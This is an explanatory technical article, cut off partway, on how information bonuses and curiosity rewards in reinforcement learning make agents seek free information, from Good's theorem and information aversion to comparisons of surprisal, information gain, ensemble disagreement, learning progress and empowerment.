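# Information-gain and curiosity bonuses as guarantees of information seeking

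## Why an agent may decline free information

In decision theory and machine learning, an information bonus is a reward that designers add to an agent's task reward so that the agent observes more than it would for the task alone. Such bonuses are mostly used in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Depending on the design, the bonus rewards reduced uncertainty, surprise, prediction errors or control over the surroundings. Most designers want the bonus to help an agent explore. It is harder to guarantee that the agent will look whenever looking is free and otherwise do its task as before.

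It is odd that an agent might need a reward to accept free information. Suppose an agent holds a ticket for a lottery that has already been drawn. It will learn the result tomorrow whatever it does, but someone offers to show it the result today at no charge. Accepting doesn't limit its later choices. Some agents accept, some are indifferent, and some refuse and would even pay to stay ignorant until tomorrow.

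An agent's belief is its probability distribution over what it does not know. Free information is an observation the agent can make without giving up anything, including later options. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do, by its own objective, with an observation than without it. Willingness to observe is the agent's disposition to accept any free information that could affect its beliefs.

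### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent which maximises expected utility never loses by free information. Let $p(s)$ be the agent's belief about the state of the world $s$, let $U(a,s)$ be the utility of act $a$ in that state, and let $e$ range over the possible results of the look. An agent that looks first picks the best act for each result, so it expects

$$\sum_e p(e)\,\max_a \sum_s p(s\mid e)\,U(a,s) \;=\; \sum_e \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,p(e\mid s)\,U(a,s)$$

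$$\ge\; \max_a \sum_e \sum_s p(s)\,p(e\mid s)\,U(a,s) \;=\; \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,U(a,s),$$

and the last expression is what it expects if it chooses at once. The equality in the upper line is Bayes' rule. The inequality holds because an agent that may choose afresh after each result can always choose the same act every time, and so do no worse than before. As Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out, the gain is strictly positive if there is any chance that the result will affect the decision.

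A standard toy problem illustrates this. A tiger is behind one of two doors with equal probability. Opening the other door gives a reward of 100, and opening the tiger's door gives nothing. An agent that opens a door at once has an expected reward of 50. If it can listen first, and listening always reveals where the tiger is, it gets 100. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, subtract 1 for listening, which leaves 99. They also prove that the value of information is never negative when the agent faces a sequence of choices.

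Others had the idea before Good. Skyrms found a version in two unpublished pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another early version to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The theorem also has a geometrical form, which helps show what goes wrong in agents that refuse free information. For a fixed act, expected utility plotted against the belief is a straight line. The agent takes the best act available, so its value at each belief is the maximum of these lines. The resulting graph is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two of its points never passes below it. In the tiger problem the value is $100\max(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left, and its graph is a V with a minimum of 50 at $p=\tfrac12$. An observation splits the present belief into several possible later beliefs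 whose average is the present one. By Jensen's inequality, the agent's average value over those later beliefs is at least its value at the present belief.

If listening is right only 85% of the time, an agent with an even belief moves to 0.85 or 0.15, and its value rises from 50 to 85 in either case. But an agent that puts 0.95 on the left door moves to about 0.99 or 0.77 after one report. Both beliefs lie on the same arm of the V, so the agent opens the right-hand door whatever it hears, and a single report is worth nothing to it.

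The holder of the lottery ticket has nothing to decide before tomorrow, so an expected-utility maximiser assigns the same value to looking as to not looking. Good's theorem implies that looking carries no expected loss, but it doesn't require the agent to look. An agent that breaks ties against looking is therefore consistent with the theorem, even though it lacks any willingness to observe.

The proof also rests on conditions that Skyrms sets out. Getting the information must be free, and its effects must be only informational. For example, in an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. In a related example from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, learning who committed the crime in a novel changes what reading the book is worth. The agent must also be sure that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose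 the act that is best according to those beliefs. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who should skip an experiment because he expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that an agent's mere uncertainty about whether it will update correctly can rationally require it to reject free and relevant information, and that there are good reasons to have such uncertainty.

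The theorem can fail under evidential decision theory too, which ranks an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would also take the visible thousand beside it. She offers you a peek into the closed box and says that her predictions are accurate for people who get this offer. An evidential agent knows that after peeking it would take both boxes whatever it saw. Taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so the agent refuses the peek. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem can also fail for agents with imprecise beliefs, who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem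 may be false as general advice, and that one should look only when looking is a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

A designer can meet many of these conditions by building an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, and by giving it a sensor that does not destroy what it measures. Neth's condition is harder to meet, because an agent that learns approximately has good reason to doubt its own updating. Even if all the conditions hold for the observation itself, an agent may still decline to look because of its preferences, its algorithm or its estimates.

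### Aversion: preferences that make knowledge unwelcome

Standard discounted expected utility adds up utility across periods and averages over chance, so it gives the same total whether a coin is tossed today or next week, as long as the payment date is fixed and nobody can act on the result in between. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents who care when uncertainty resolves, and showed that no single utility function over the payoffs can represent their choices. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, extended these preferences to strategies in sequential decision problems.

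The agent values its prospects step by step, backwards from the end. In the notation of Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*,

$$V_t = W\big(c_t,\; E[V_{t+1}]\big),$$

where $c_t$ is what the agent consumes at time $t$, $E[V_{t+1}]$ is the expected value of what follows, and $W$ combines the two. If $W$ is a straight line in its second argument, this is ordinary discounted expected utility and timing drops out. If $W$ curves, timing matters, and the direction of the curve settles which way.

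An agent will receive a prize at date 2 whose utility is 1 or 0 with equal probability. At date 0 it chooses whether to learn the result at date 1 or wait until date 2. At date 1 it calculates the prize's expected utility $x$ from what it knows by then and applies $f(x)=\sqrt{x}$. At date 0 it averages $f(x)$ over what it might know at date 1.

$$\text{learning early: } \tfrac12\sqrt{1}+\tfrac12\sqrt{0}=0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{learning late: } \sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0}\approx 0.707$$

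The agent declines to learn the outcome early. The prize, the odds and the date of payment are the same either way. The only difference is whether the agent averages before or after taking the root. With $f(x)=x$, learning early and learning late both give 0.5. With $f(x)=x^2$, learning early gives 0.5 and learning late gives 0.25, so the agent prefers to learn early. In *Recursive utility and preferences for information*, Skiadas (1998) states the general result that an agent is information-seeking if $f$ is convex and information-averse if $f$ is concave. Among plans with identical consumption, an information-averse agent weakly prefers the one that gives it less information.

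The aversion in the example is large. A late-resolving ticket with winning chance $q$ is worth $\sqrt{q}$ to this agent, so a one-in-four chance that it learns about late is worth as much as an even chance that it learns about early. With an even chance of winning, it would give up to half of that chance to avoid learning the result a day sooner. This choice is correct by the agent's own objective, under which the value of information is $0.5-0.707$, or about $-0.207$. Good's theorem does not apply because the curve removes the convexity that the theorem requires.

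Economists distinguish this intrinsic attitude from the use of information for planning. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) contrast a "pure psychic preference" for early or late resolution of consumption risk with early news about income, which can help a person plan. Grant, Kajii and Polak (1998), in *Intrinsic Preference for Information*, likewise study agents who value information both for planning and for itself. The two motives can conflict. Skiadas gives the example of someone who puts off seeing a doctor for fear of bad news, though an early diagnosis would help, and notes that the benefit of planning can outweigh the dislike.

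Suppose bad news at date 1 allows a remedy that raises the utility of the losing outcome from 0 to $m$, where $m$ is small enough that nobody would use the remedy without the news. For the square-root agent, learning early is then worth $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt{m})$. This exceeds 0.707, the value of not learning early, only when $m$ is above about 0.172. An expected-utility maximiser would gain $m/2$ from learning early, so the square-root agent turns down information worth up to about 0.086 in ordinary expected utility. Its preference about timing now worsens its results on the task.

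Preferences in this class can produce concave curves but do not always. The Epstein–Zin preferences common in finance belong to the same class, and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, treats them as favoring early information even when it has no use.

Another reason to decline information is dislike of ambiguity, meaning not knowing the probabilities themselves. Li (2020), in *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, starts from evidence that people often decline free information, and shows that ambiguity aversion can make an agent with consistent plans dislike partial information. But Strzalecki finds that many familiar models of ambiguity aversion imply a preference for resolving uncertainty earlier, and that only one, in which the agent judges each option by the worst probability it considers possible,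 implies indifference to timing. Alaoui, in *The value of useless information*, models agents who would rather never see the outcome.

### Blindness: algorithms that do not count what a look is worth

An agent with ordinary preferences may still decline information because the procedure that picks its actions ignores the value of information. The simplest such procedure is myopic, meaning it maximises only the next payment. Suppose one lever pays 0.6 on every pull, and another pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. A myopic agent compares 0.6 with 0.5 and never pulls the unknown lever. With ten pulls to come, staying with the known lever yields 6, while trying the unknown lever once and then using the better one yields 7.7 on average. The myopic agent misses this gain because it counts the expected loss of 0.1 on the trial but not the value of what it would learn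 for later pulls.

The same agent is indifferent to a free look at the unknown lever, because looking earns no reward in the next step. An ordinary learner is in much the same position, because it scores each action by the rewards that have followed it and not by what the action reveals. This changes only after it has happened to look and then happened to use what it saw.

An agent that plans further ahead can still fail to seek useful information. The standard model for acting without seeing the full state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent holds a belief about the state and updates it after each observation. An exact solution values information correctly, but exact solutions are intractable in the worst case, so engineers take shortcuts. Arora and colleagues examine a popular group of these. Hindsight optimisation plans as if the agent's uncertainty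 could not change. QMDP, named for the action values (Q) of the fully observed problem, plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. Robotics researchers also train policies to imitate a planner that knows the true state. Arora and colleagues argue that such methods never take an action that would be pointless to someone who already knew the state, which rules out gathering information. For example, someone who knows which door the tiger is behind has no reason to listen for it. An agent that opens a door without listening gives up an expected net gain of 49, because listening raises the expected reward by 50 and carries a penalty of 1.

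The tiger problem does not fit every method in the group. Under the formula that Arora and colleagues give, QMDP would assign a value of 99 to listening and 50 to opening either door, so it would listen. But it would also assign 99 to an idle pause with the same penalty as listening, because it treats the uncertainty as gone after any step. If the pause had a slightly smaller penalty, QMDP would pause instead. This is perhaps a clearer example of ignoring the value of information than the one Arora and colleagues describe.

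A planner that is sound in principle can also neglect useful information when it is short of computing time. POMCP, a widely used planner, simulates many possible futures and spends most of its simulations on actions that have earned high rewards so far. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, observes that POMCP ignores information-gathering when there is a long delay between an observation and its use. In early simulations, gathering information lowers the reward and brings no benefit, so the planner favors other actions before it reaches the futures where the information is useful. Pokharel adds a term for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to the rule that chooses which action to simulate next, and reports significantly better results than POMCP, though only on one test problem, which involves navigating a hallway. The added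 term changes the search but not the task reward, so it is a milder intervention than rewarding the agent for information.

An agent that is blind to information and one that is averse to it both decline it when it is free, so that choice alone doesn't distinguish them. The difference shows when reward is at stake, because the averse square-root agent would give up some reward to avoid the information, while a blind agent would give up none to avoid it or to get it.

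### Biased estimates: agents that avoid correction

A more recent account makes refusal depend on what the agent wrongly believes about its own prospects. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers agents that pursue better-than-expected outcomes in place of reward itself. Let $V(s)$ be the true value of a state, the discounted reward the agent will on average collect from there, and let $\hat V(s)$ be its estimate. At each step the agent experiences a reward prediction error,

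$$\delta_t = R(s_t) + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of these errors, and its estimates stay fixed meanwhile, the intermediate estimates cancel and the sum comes to

$$U(s) = V(s) - \hat V(s).$$

So where the agent overestimates its prospects, $U$ is negative and it can expect disappointment. Gershman predicts that it will avoid information there, and seek information where it has underestimated them. He also explains this in terms of delay. Suppose a state is worth 0.5 and the agent's estimate is 0.8. Correcting the estimate now produces a negative prediction error of size 0.3, but with a discount factor of 0.9, delaying the correction by ten steps reduces the error's discounted size to about 0.10.

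Gershman cites evidence from both people and animals. Eil and Rao found in 2011 that people tend to avoid information about their own attractiveness or intelligence after a hint that it may be unflattering. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend both to underestimate their risk and to avoid the genetic test. Pigeons, by contrast, sometimes accept less food in exchange for information. Kendall found in 1974 that they chose an option that gave food half the time over one that always did, but only when coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman reconciles this with his model by supposing that the wait between light and food makes the pigeons underrate the reward. That is plausible, and suboptimal choice does appear mainly when the wait is long, but he infers this pessimism from the model, and nobody in these studies measured it.

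The account also applies more narrowly than its plain statement might suggest. An ordinary reward-maximising agent that overrates a state will go there, get less than it expected and revise its estimate. Only an agent that gives weight to prediction errors themselves will avoid the state. Gershman notes that with the estimate held fixed, maximising $U$ is the same as maximising $V$ up to a constant, so the formula alone gives the agent no reason to decline information. The agent must decline either because it is choosing among goals that it overrates to different degrees or because it wants to postpone bad news.

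### The repair and what it has to achieve

The common repair is the same whatever the cause. The designer replaces the task reward $r$ with

$$r' = r + \beta\, b,$$

where $b$ is a bonus for observing and $\beta$, the bonus weight, sets how much it counts. How well this works depends a good deal on why the agent was not looking. The square-root agent needs a payment of more than 0.207 in the worked case (how large the weight must be in general is a separate calculation), and it goes on disliking the news that it takes the money to hear. For a blind agent any positive bonus is enough to break the tie on a free look, but the agent still has no idea what the knowledge is good for, and the bonus pays it equally for facts it can use and facts it cannot. For an agent with inflated estimates the bonus may be needed only for a while, because each look it accepts narrows the gap that made looking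 unpleasant.

A bonus counts as a guarantee of information seeking only if it meets two conditions. First, the agent must accept every free signal that could change its beliefs, including the lottery result that Good's theorem allows it to ignore. Second, the agent must otherwise act as it would if it were soundly pursuing the original objective, given what it knows.

Each demand is easy to meet alone, since a huge $\beta$ will make almost any agent look and $\beta=0$ distorts nothing. But a bonus also applies to looks that aren't free. Suppose listening for the tiger reduces reward by 60 instead of 1. Knowing which door is safe still raises the expected reward by only 50, so the agent does better to open a door at random, for an expected reward of 50. With a bonus of 11 for learning where the tiger is, the agent instead listens and opens the safe door, for a total of 51 including the bonus,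 of which 40 is task reward.

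## What information gain, surprise and prediction error pay for

In the tiger example, the bonus $b$ was just a number. A designer has to calculate it from something inside the agent, and the usual ways of calculating it reward different things. To meet the first condition for a guarantee, the bonus must be positive for every observation that could change the agent's beliefs. The second condition is easier to meet if the bonus is zero for all other observations, because the agent then has no reason to seek them.

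Three signals help compare the candidates. The first is a coin the agent knows is fair. The second is a bent coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent thinks both cases are equally likely. The third is a lamp the agent knows is always on. Only the bent coin can teach the agent anything, because each flip is evidence about which way the coin is bent.

### Prediction error and surprisal

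Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should earn a reward in proportion to its own prediction errors. The agent keeps a model that predicts the next state of its surroundings, $\hat s_{t+1}$, from the present state and the action it takes. When the actual next state $s_{t+1}$ arrives, the bonus is the distance between the two:

$$b_t = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert .$$

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) treats a family of later bonuses as variants of this one that differ only in how they measure the error.

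The distance between two raw camera images is a poor measure of prediction error, since most of the pixels may have nothing to do with the agent. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and colleagues therefore predicted features instead of pixels. One neural network reduces each state to a short list of numbers, and another is trained to infer from two successive lists which action the agent took in between. The two networks train together, so the lists come to hold whatever helps to identify the action. A forward model then predicts the next list, and its error is the bonus. A survey, *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022), reports that the method made learning from raw pixels more efficient in the video games Super Mario Bros and VizDoom.

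An agent whose model gives probabilities can use Shannon surprisal instead. The surprisal of an observation $y$ is $-\log_2 P(y)$, where $P(y)$ is the probability the agent gave it beforehand. A result with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) sorts 18 measures of surprise and shows that some are the same measure on a different scale. For example, squared prediction error always rises and falls with surprisal if the agent's prediction is a bell curve with a fixed spread.

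On the first flip, the agent gives heads a probability of 0.5 for either coin. For the fair coin, this is the known chance of heads. For the bent coin, it is the average of the two possible chances, 0.9 and 0.1. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, both coins give a squared error of 0.25 and a surprisal of 1 bit. Both measures are zero for the lamp. Surprisal is positive for every informative look, because a look can be informative only if the agent is unsure of the result. But it is just as high when the agent is unsure only because of chance, as with the fair coin.

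### Familiarity and disagreement

Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation in 2019. The designer gives a network $f$ fixed random weights, then trains a second network $\hat f$ to reproduce its output on the agent's observations. The bonus is the second network's error, $\lVert \hat f(y) - f(y)\rVert^2$. Because $f$ is deterministic, there is no randomness in what $\hat f$ has to learn, and its error shrinks as the observation becomes familiar. Bhaskara and Wang describe the result as a soft count of visits.

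Comparing the three signals shows that unfamiliar observations can be uninformative and familiar ones informative. The agent gets a bonus for the lamp until $\hat f$ has learned what a lit lamp looks like, even though the agent knew all along that the lamp would be on. An agent that has seen thousands of heads and tails from other coins gets almost no bonus for its first flip of the bent coin, even though that flip is informative.

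Another bonus rewards the agent where several models trained on the same experience disagree. Pathak and colleagues' 2019 version uses the variance of the models' predictions as the bonus. Suppose half of the models predict that the bent coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other half predict 10%. The variance is then 0.16. For the fair coin, every model predicts 0.5 and the variance is zero, as it is for the lamp. The expected squared error on the bent coin is the sum of this disagreement and the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the bend: $0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09$.

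Rewarding disagreement among several models comes much closer to what the designer wants, but it is still inexact. Suppose one hypothesis says that a dial always reads 0.5 and another says that it reads 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both predict 0.5 on average, so the variance between their mean predictions is zero, even though a single reading would show which is right. Trained networks can also agree because they all make the same mistake. Bhaskara and Wang point out that training and running several models takes a lot of compute.

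### Information gain and Bayesian surprise

Information gain measures the change in belief directly. Let $h$ range over the hypotheses that the agent considers possible, and let $p(h)$ be its belief. The entropy of the belief is $H[p(h)] = -\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h)$, which is 0 for a certain belief and 1 bit for an even belief between two hypotheses. The expected information gain from an observation $y$ is

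$$I \;=\; H[p(h)] - E_y\,H[p(h\mid y)] \;=\; H[p(y)] - E_h\,H[p(y\mid h)] .$$

The first form is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief. Its use for choosing experiments goes back to a 1956 paper by Lindley. The second form is the average surprisal the agent expects, minus the average surprisal it would still expect if it knew the right hypothesis. For the bent coin this is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits, where 0.469 is the entropy of a flip with a known 90% bias. For the fair coin it is $1-1=0$, and for the lamp $0-0=0$. Unlike surprisal and familiarity, the gain is zero exactly when no result could change the belief, which happens when each result has the same probability under every hypothesis in the belief.

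Information gain is hard to compute. The first form requires computing a new belief for every possible observation. *BALD and BED* (2022) explains that Houlsby and colleagues used the second form to avoid this. Both forms require the agent to know how likely each observation is under each hypothesis. Even with such a model, exact calculation is often computationally demanding or intractable, as *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) notes.

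They suggest a shortcut: reward the agent for guessing the unknown correctly. The expected reward for the best guess is the largest probability in the belief, and they prove that this stays within a fixed distance of the negative entropy, up to a constant. But the approximation can give no value to an informative observation. After one head from the bent coin, the agent is 90% sure that the coin favors heads. Another head would make it 98.8% sure, and a tail would bring it back to 50%. On average its best guess will be right 90% of the time whether it flips again or not, so the guessing reward gives it no reason to flip, even though the expected information gain is 0.211 bits. A single report was worthless to the confident agent in the tiger problem for the same reason, and a bonus was supposed to fix that.

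Bayesian surprise is what the agent actually experiences when one particular observation arrives. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the new belief and the old:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}) = \sum_h p_{\text{new}}(h)\,\log_2\frac{p_{\text{new}}(h)}{p_{\text{old}}(h)} .$$

Baldi proposed a measure of this kind in 2002, and Itti and Baldi used it to study what draws people's attention. VIME, an exploration method that Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, applies it to large neural networks. The agent's model is a network with a probability distribution over its weights, and the bonus is the approximate divergence of the updated distribution from the previous one.

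The bonus depends on which of the two beliefs comes first. Baldi's original definition, as Modirshanechi and colleagues give it, puts the old belief first. The bonus for the first flip of the bent coin is then 0.737 bits instead of 0.531, and the bonus for any observation that rules out a hypothesis is infinite. Perfectly reliable listening for the tiger would therefore give an infinite bonus, compared with 1 bit when the new belief comes first. The average bonus equals the information gain only with the new belief first.

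Both quantities depend on which hypotheses the agent considers possible, so a bonus for information gain can make an agent resolve uncertainty it already has but can't make it question what it assumes. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay derived criteria for three different targets of learning and warned that all of them assume the hypothesis space is correct. If an agent assigns probability 1 to a coin being fair, it will never change its mind, even if the coin lands heads nine times in ten. A long run of heads then produces no Bayesian surprise, and the expected information gain from the next flip remains zero.

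### Learning progress

In a second 1991 paper, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead of its errors. In the one-step version that Bhaskara and Wang describe, the agent observes the next state, updates its model, and scores the old and new models on that same observation:

$$b_t = e_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1}) - e_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1}),$$

where $e$ is the prediction error. An ideal Bayesian learner earns nothing from the fair coin, because its prediction doesn't change. If its first flip of the bent coin comes up heads, its prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.032, so the bonus is 0.218.

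A learner that isn't ideal may do worse. A program might keep a running estimate of the chance that a fair coin lands heads, and move it a tenth of the way towards each result. If the estimate is 0.5 and the coin lands heads, the estimate moves to 0.55 and the error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The program gets a bonus of 0.05 although it has learned nothing, and it will get about as much on the next flip. Its bonus is always a tenth of its prediction error, so for this program learning progress is just prediction error with a smaller weight. Bhaskara and Wang expect the bonus to fade for unlearnable events as training proceeds, but that seems to require updates that shrink over time. They do criticise the one-step measure as noisy, and propose subtracting a learned estimate of the error that would remain after full training.

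### Many flips

The differences grow as the agent keeps flipping. These are the average payments, with an ideal learner and an ensemble whose members hold each hypothesis in proportion to its probability:

| Bonus | Fair coin, each flip | Bent coin, flip 1 | Bent coin, flip 2 | Bent coin, long run | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.148 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Surprisal (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0 |
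| Random network distillation | positive, then 0 | positive | positive | 0 | positive, then 0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0 | 0.16 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.218 | 0.093 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain, average Bayesian surprise (bits) | 0 | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that collects surprisal has no preference between the coins on the first flip. From the second flip on, it prefers the fair coin because the bent one has become more predictable. Over a hundred flips, the fair coin yields 100 bits of surprisal and the bent coin about 48. This preference for less predictable outcomes is why such agents have trouble near sources of noise.

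Information gain runs out. The agent started with 1 bit of uncertainty about the bend, so it can't expect to gain more than 1 bit in total. It gains an average of 0.957 bits over five flips and 0.997 bits over ten. After that, the bonus has almost no influence, and the task reward determines what the agent does.

### Realised and expected gain

The table gives averages, but the bonus for a single observation can be very different. Suppose the bent coin lands heads and then tails. The first flip moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second moves it back to 0.5. If the bonus is the realised fall in entropy, the agent gains 0.531 bits and then loses 0.531. If the bonus is Bayesian surprise, it gains 0.531 bits and then another 0.737.

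A better example is an agent that is 90% sure of a hypothesis and receives a noisy report that is right 80% of the time. If the report contradicts the hypothesis, the agent's confidence in it falls to $0.18/0.26 \approx 0.69$.

| Report | Probability | New belief | Fall in entropy (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | 0.74 | 0.973 | 0.290 | 0.058 |
| contradicts | 0.26 | 0.692 | −0.421 | 0.237 |
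| average | | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

After a contrary report the agent is less certain than before, so its entropy rises by about 0.42 bits and an entropy bonus fines it. Yet it has learned something, and Bayesian surprise pays it about 0.24 bits. The difference between the two payments is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}) - \big(H[p_{\text{old}}]-H[p_{\text{new}}]\big) = \sum_h \big(p_{\text{new}}(h)-p_{\text{old}}(h)\big)\log_2\frac{1}{p_{\text{old}}(h)} .$$

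The right-hand side is positive when probability moves towards hypotheses that the agent had thought unlikely. It averages to zero because the agent's possible new beliefs average to its old belief. Good's theorem relies on the same fact. Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2014), in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*, show that the two averages are equal for an agent that chooses where to sample next.

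Kulick and colleagues also think that the shared average is a flawed guide. In one of their examples, early data favored the wrong one of two models, raising its probability to about 90%. An agent that picked each next sample for the largest expected fall in entropy then sampled close to the points it already had, where it was likely to confirm its mistake. The agent recovered faster when it maximized the expected divergence with the old belief as the first argument, which favors samples that could overturn that belief. Their objection concerns which look an agent chooses. Information gain still gives the agent a reason to accept any informative look it can get without giving anything up.

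*Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler, 2016) uses another realised measure. Its agents ask questions about a hidden object, for example by uncovering small blocks of an image. The reward for each question is the change in the log-probability that the model gives to the truth, so the trainer must know the answer to compute it. In the noisy-report example, a contrary report would give the agent a reward of −0.38 bits if its original hypothesis was right and 1.62 bits if it was wrong. The overall average is again 0.105 bits.

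An agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer one of these payments to another, since their averages are equal. A risk-averse agent does. Suppose it counts losses twice as heavily as gains. With the entropy bonus, the noisy report has a value of

$$0.74\times 0.290 - 2\times 0.26\times 0.421 \approx -0.005,$$

so the agent declines a free and informative look because of the bonus that was meant to encourage it. Raising the bonus weight $\beta$ doesn't help, because it multiplies the fines as well as the gains.

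Bayesian surprise is never negative, so it can't have this effect, but the reward can still be uncertain. If the 90% confident agent learns the truth from a perfectly reliable report, its entropy falls by 0.469 bits whatever the answer is, while Bayesian surprise is 0.152 bits for the expected answer and 3.32 bits for the other. A very risk-averse agent would value that uncertain reward at little more than 0.152 bits.

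The designer can avoid both problems by calculating the expected gain before the agent looks and giving it as a fixed bonus. The bonus is then 0.105 bits for the noisy report and 0.469 for the reliable one, regardless of what the report turns out to contain. This is especially useful for an agent like the square-root agent, which already dislikes learning its fate early, because a fixed bonus doesn't add a second lottery to the one it already faces. However, calculating the expected gain takes more computation, because the agent has to average over everything it might see, whereas a realised bonus needs only the one update that the agent was going to make anyway. That is probably a good part of why methods such as VIME give the bonus after the observation.

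### Six rewards compared

The coins show what each bonus measures but not how an agent behaves when it has to travel to find things out. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, simulated agents that explored artificial mazes for one of six rewards and for nothing else:

- novelty, which is higher for states that the agent has seldom visited;
- surprise, meaning the surprisal of each move's outcome;
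- information gain;
- a simple form of empowerment, a measure of control;
- the maximum occupancy principle, which adds a reward for varied actions to surprisal;
- successor-predecessor exploration, which favors states that are hard to reach from elsewhere.

Their "information gain" is the divergence between the agent's successive predictions for a move, with the old prediction as the first argument, rather than between its successive beliefs about hypotheses. For the first flip of the bent coin, it would be 0.38 bits instead of 0.531. But it is also zero when an observation doesn't change the agent's model.

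Each maze had 100 states, arranged as rooms and corridors. Some mazes had a "sink" room that many paths led into, some had a "source" room with many paths out, and some had a room where actions had partly random results. Others were neutral or mixed these features. The agents knew nothing at the start, estimated the effect of each action by Bayesian updating, and planned with the learned model. In the main comparison, they took 2,000 steps in each of 50 mazes of every type. Gruaz and colleagues scored them on three objectives: how many states they discovered, how accurate their models were, and how evenly they spread their visits.

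No reward was best in every case. Across 135 further variants of the mazes, agents that sought information gain did best on average at discovering states and learning an accurate model, while agents that sought novelty did best at spreading their visits evenly. The results also depended heavily on the maze's layout. In mazes with a sink, novelty-seekers discovered states fastest, because agents that sought surprise or information gain kept trying every action and so kept falling into the sink. When Gruaz and colleagues changed one maze from a straight line to a branching tree, novelty went from one of the best rewards for discovery to one of the worst. A reward that combined novelty and information gain equally came close to the best score on all three objectives.

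The agents' long-run behavior matched the coin example. Surprise-seekers eventually spent much of their time in the random room. Agents that sought information gain acted more and more randomly as their models became accurate and the reward disappeared. Empowerment-seekers explored badly, because an agent that doesn't yet know what its actions do in a region estimates that it has little control there.

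It can be hard to identify a bonus from recorded rewards. Gruaz and colleagues also calculated all six rewards for an agent that moved at random. During learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, because both are high for unfamiliar actions and low for familiar, predictable ones. Yet agents that sought surprise behaved quite differently from agents that sought information gain. A designer who logs both rewards during early training might easily conclude that they are interchangeable.

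These agents had advantages that large systems lack. They had perfect memory and a small, countable world, and Gruaz and colleagues tuned the randomness of the agents' choices separately for each combination of reward, objective and maze type. In further tests with a task reward hidden in the maze, information gain was best for finding a reward that had been there from the start and for reaching one whose location the agent learned later, while novelty was best for finding one that appeared without notice. But the agents never had to weigh a bonus against a task, because they pursued only the bonus until they learned the reward's location, and only the reward after that.

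## Empowerment: a reward for control, not for knowledge

The empowerment-seekers in those mazes explored badly partly because empowerment was never a measure of learning. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed scoring a situation by how much an agent could do in it and notice itself doing. They treat the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of actions, and its own sensor later receives a reading. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the largest amount of information the actions could carry to the reading:

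$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) \;=\; \max_{p(a)} I(A;Y\mid s) \;=\; \max_{p(a)}\big(H[Y\mid s]-H[Y\mid A,s]\big).$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, and $Y$ is the reading after the last of them. The first entropy measures how varied the readings could be. The second measures the variety that remains once the actions are known, which the agent therefore doesn't control. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, but the agent need not behave in the way that attains it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) scores a human's situation in this way, and uses the maximising behaviour only to score the state.

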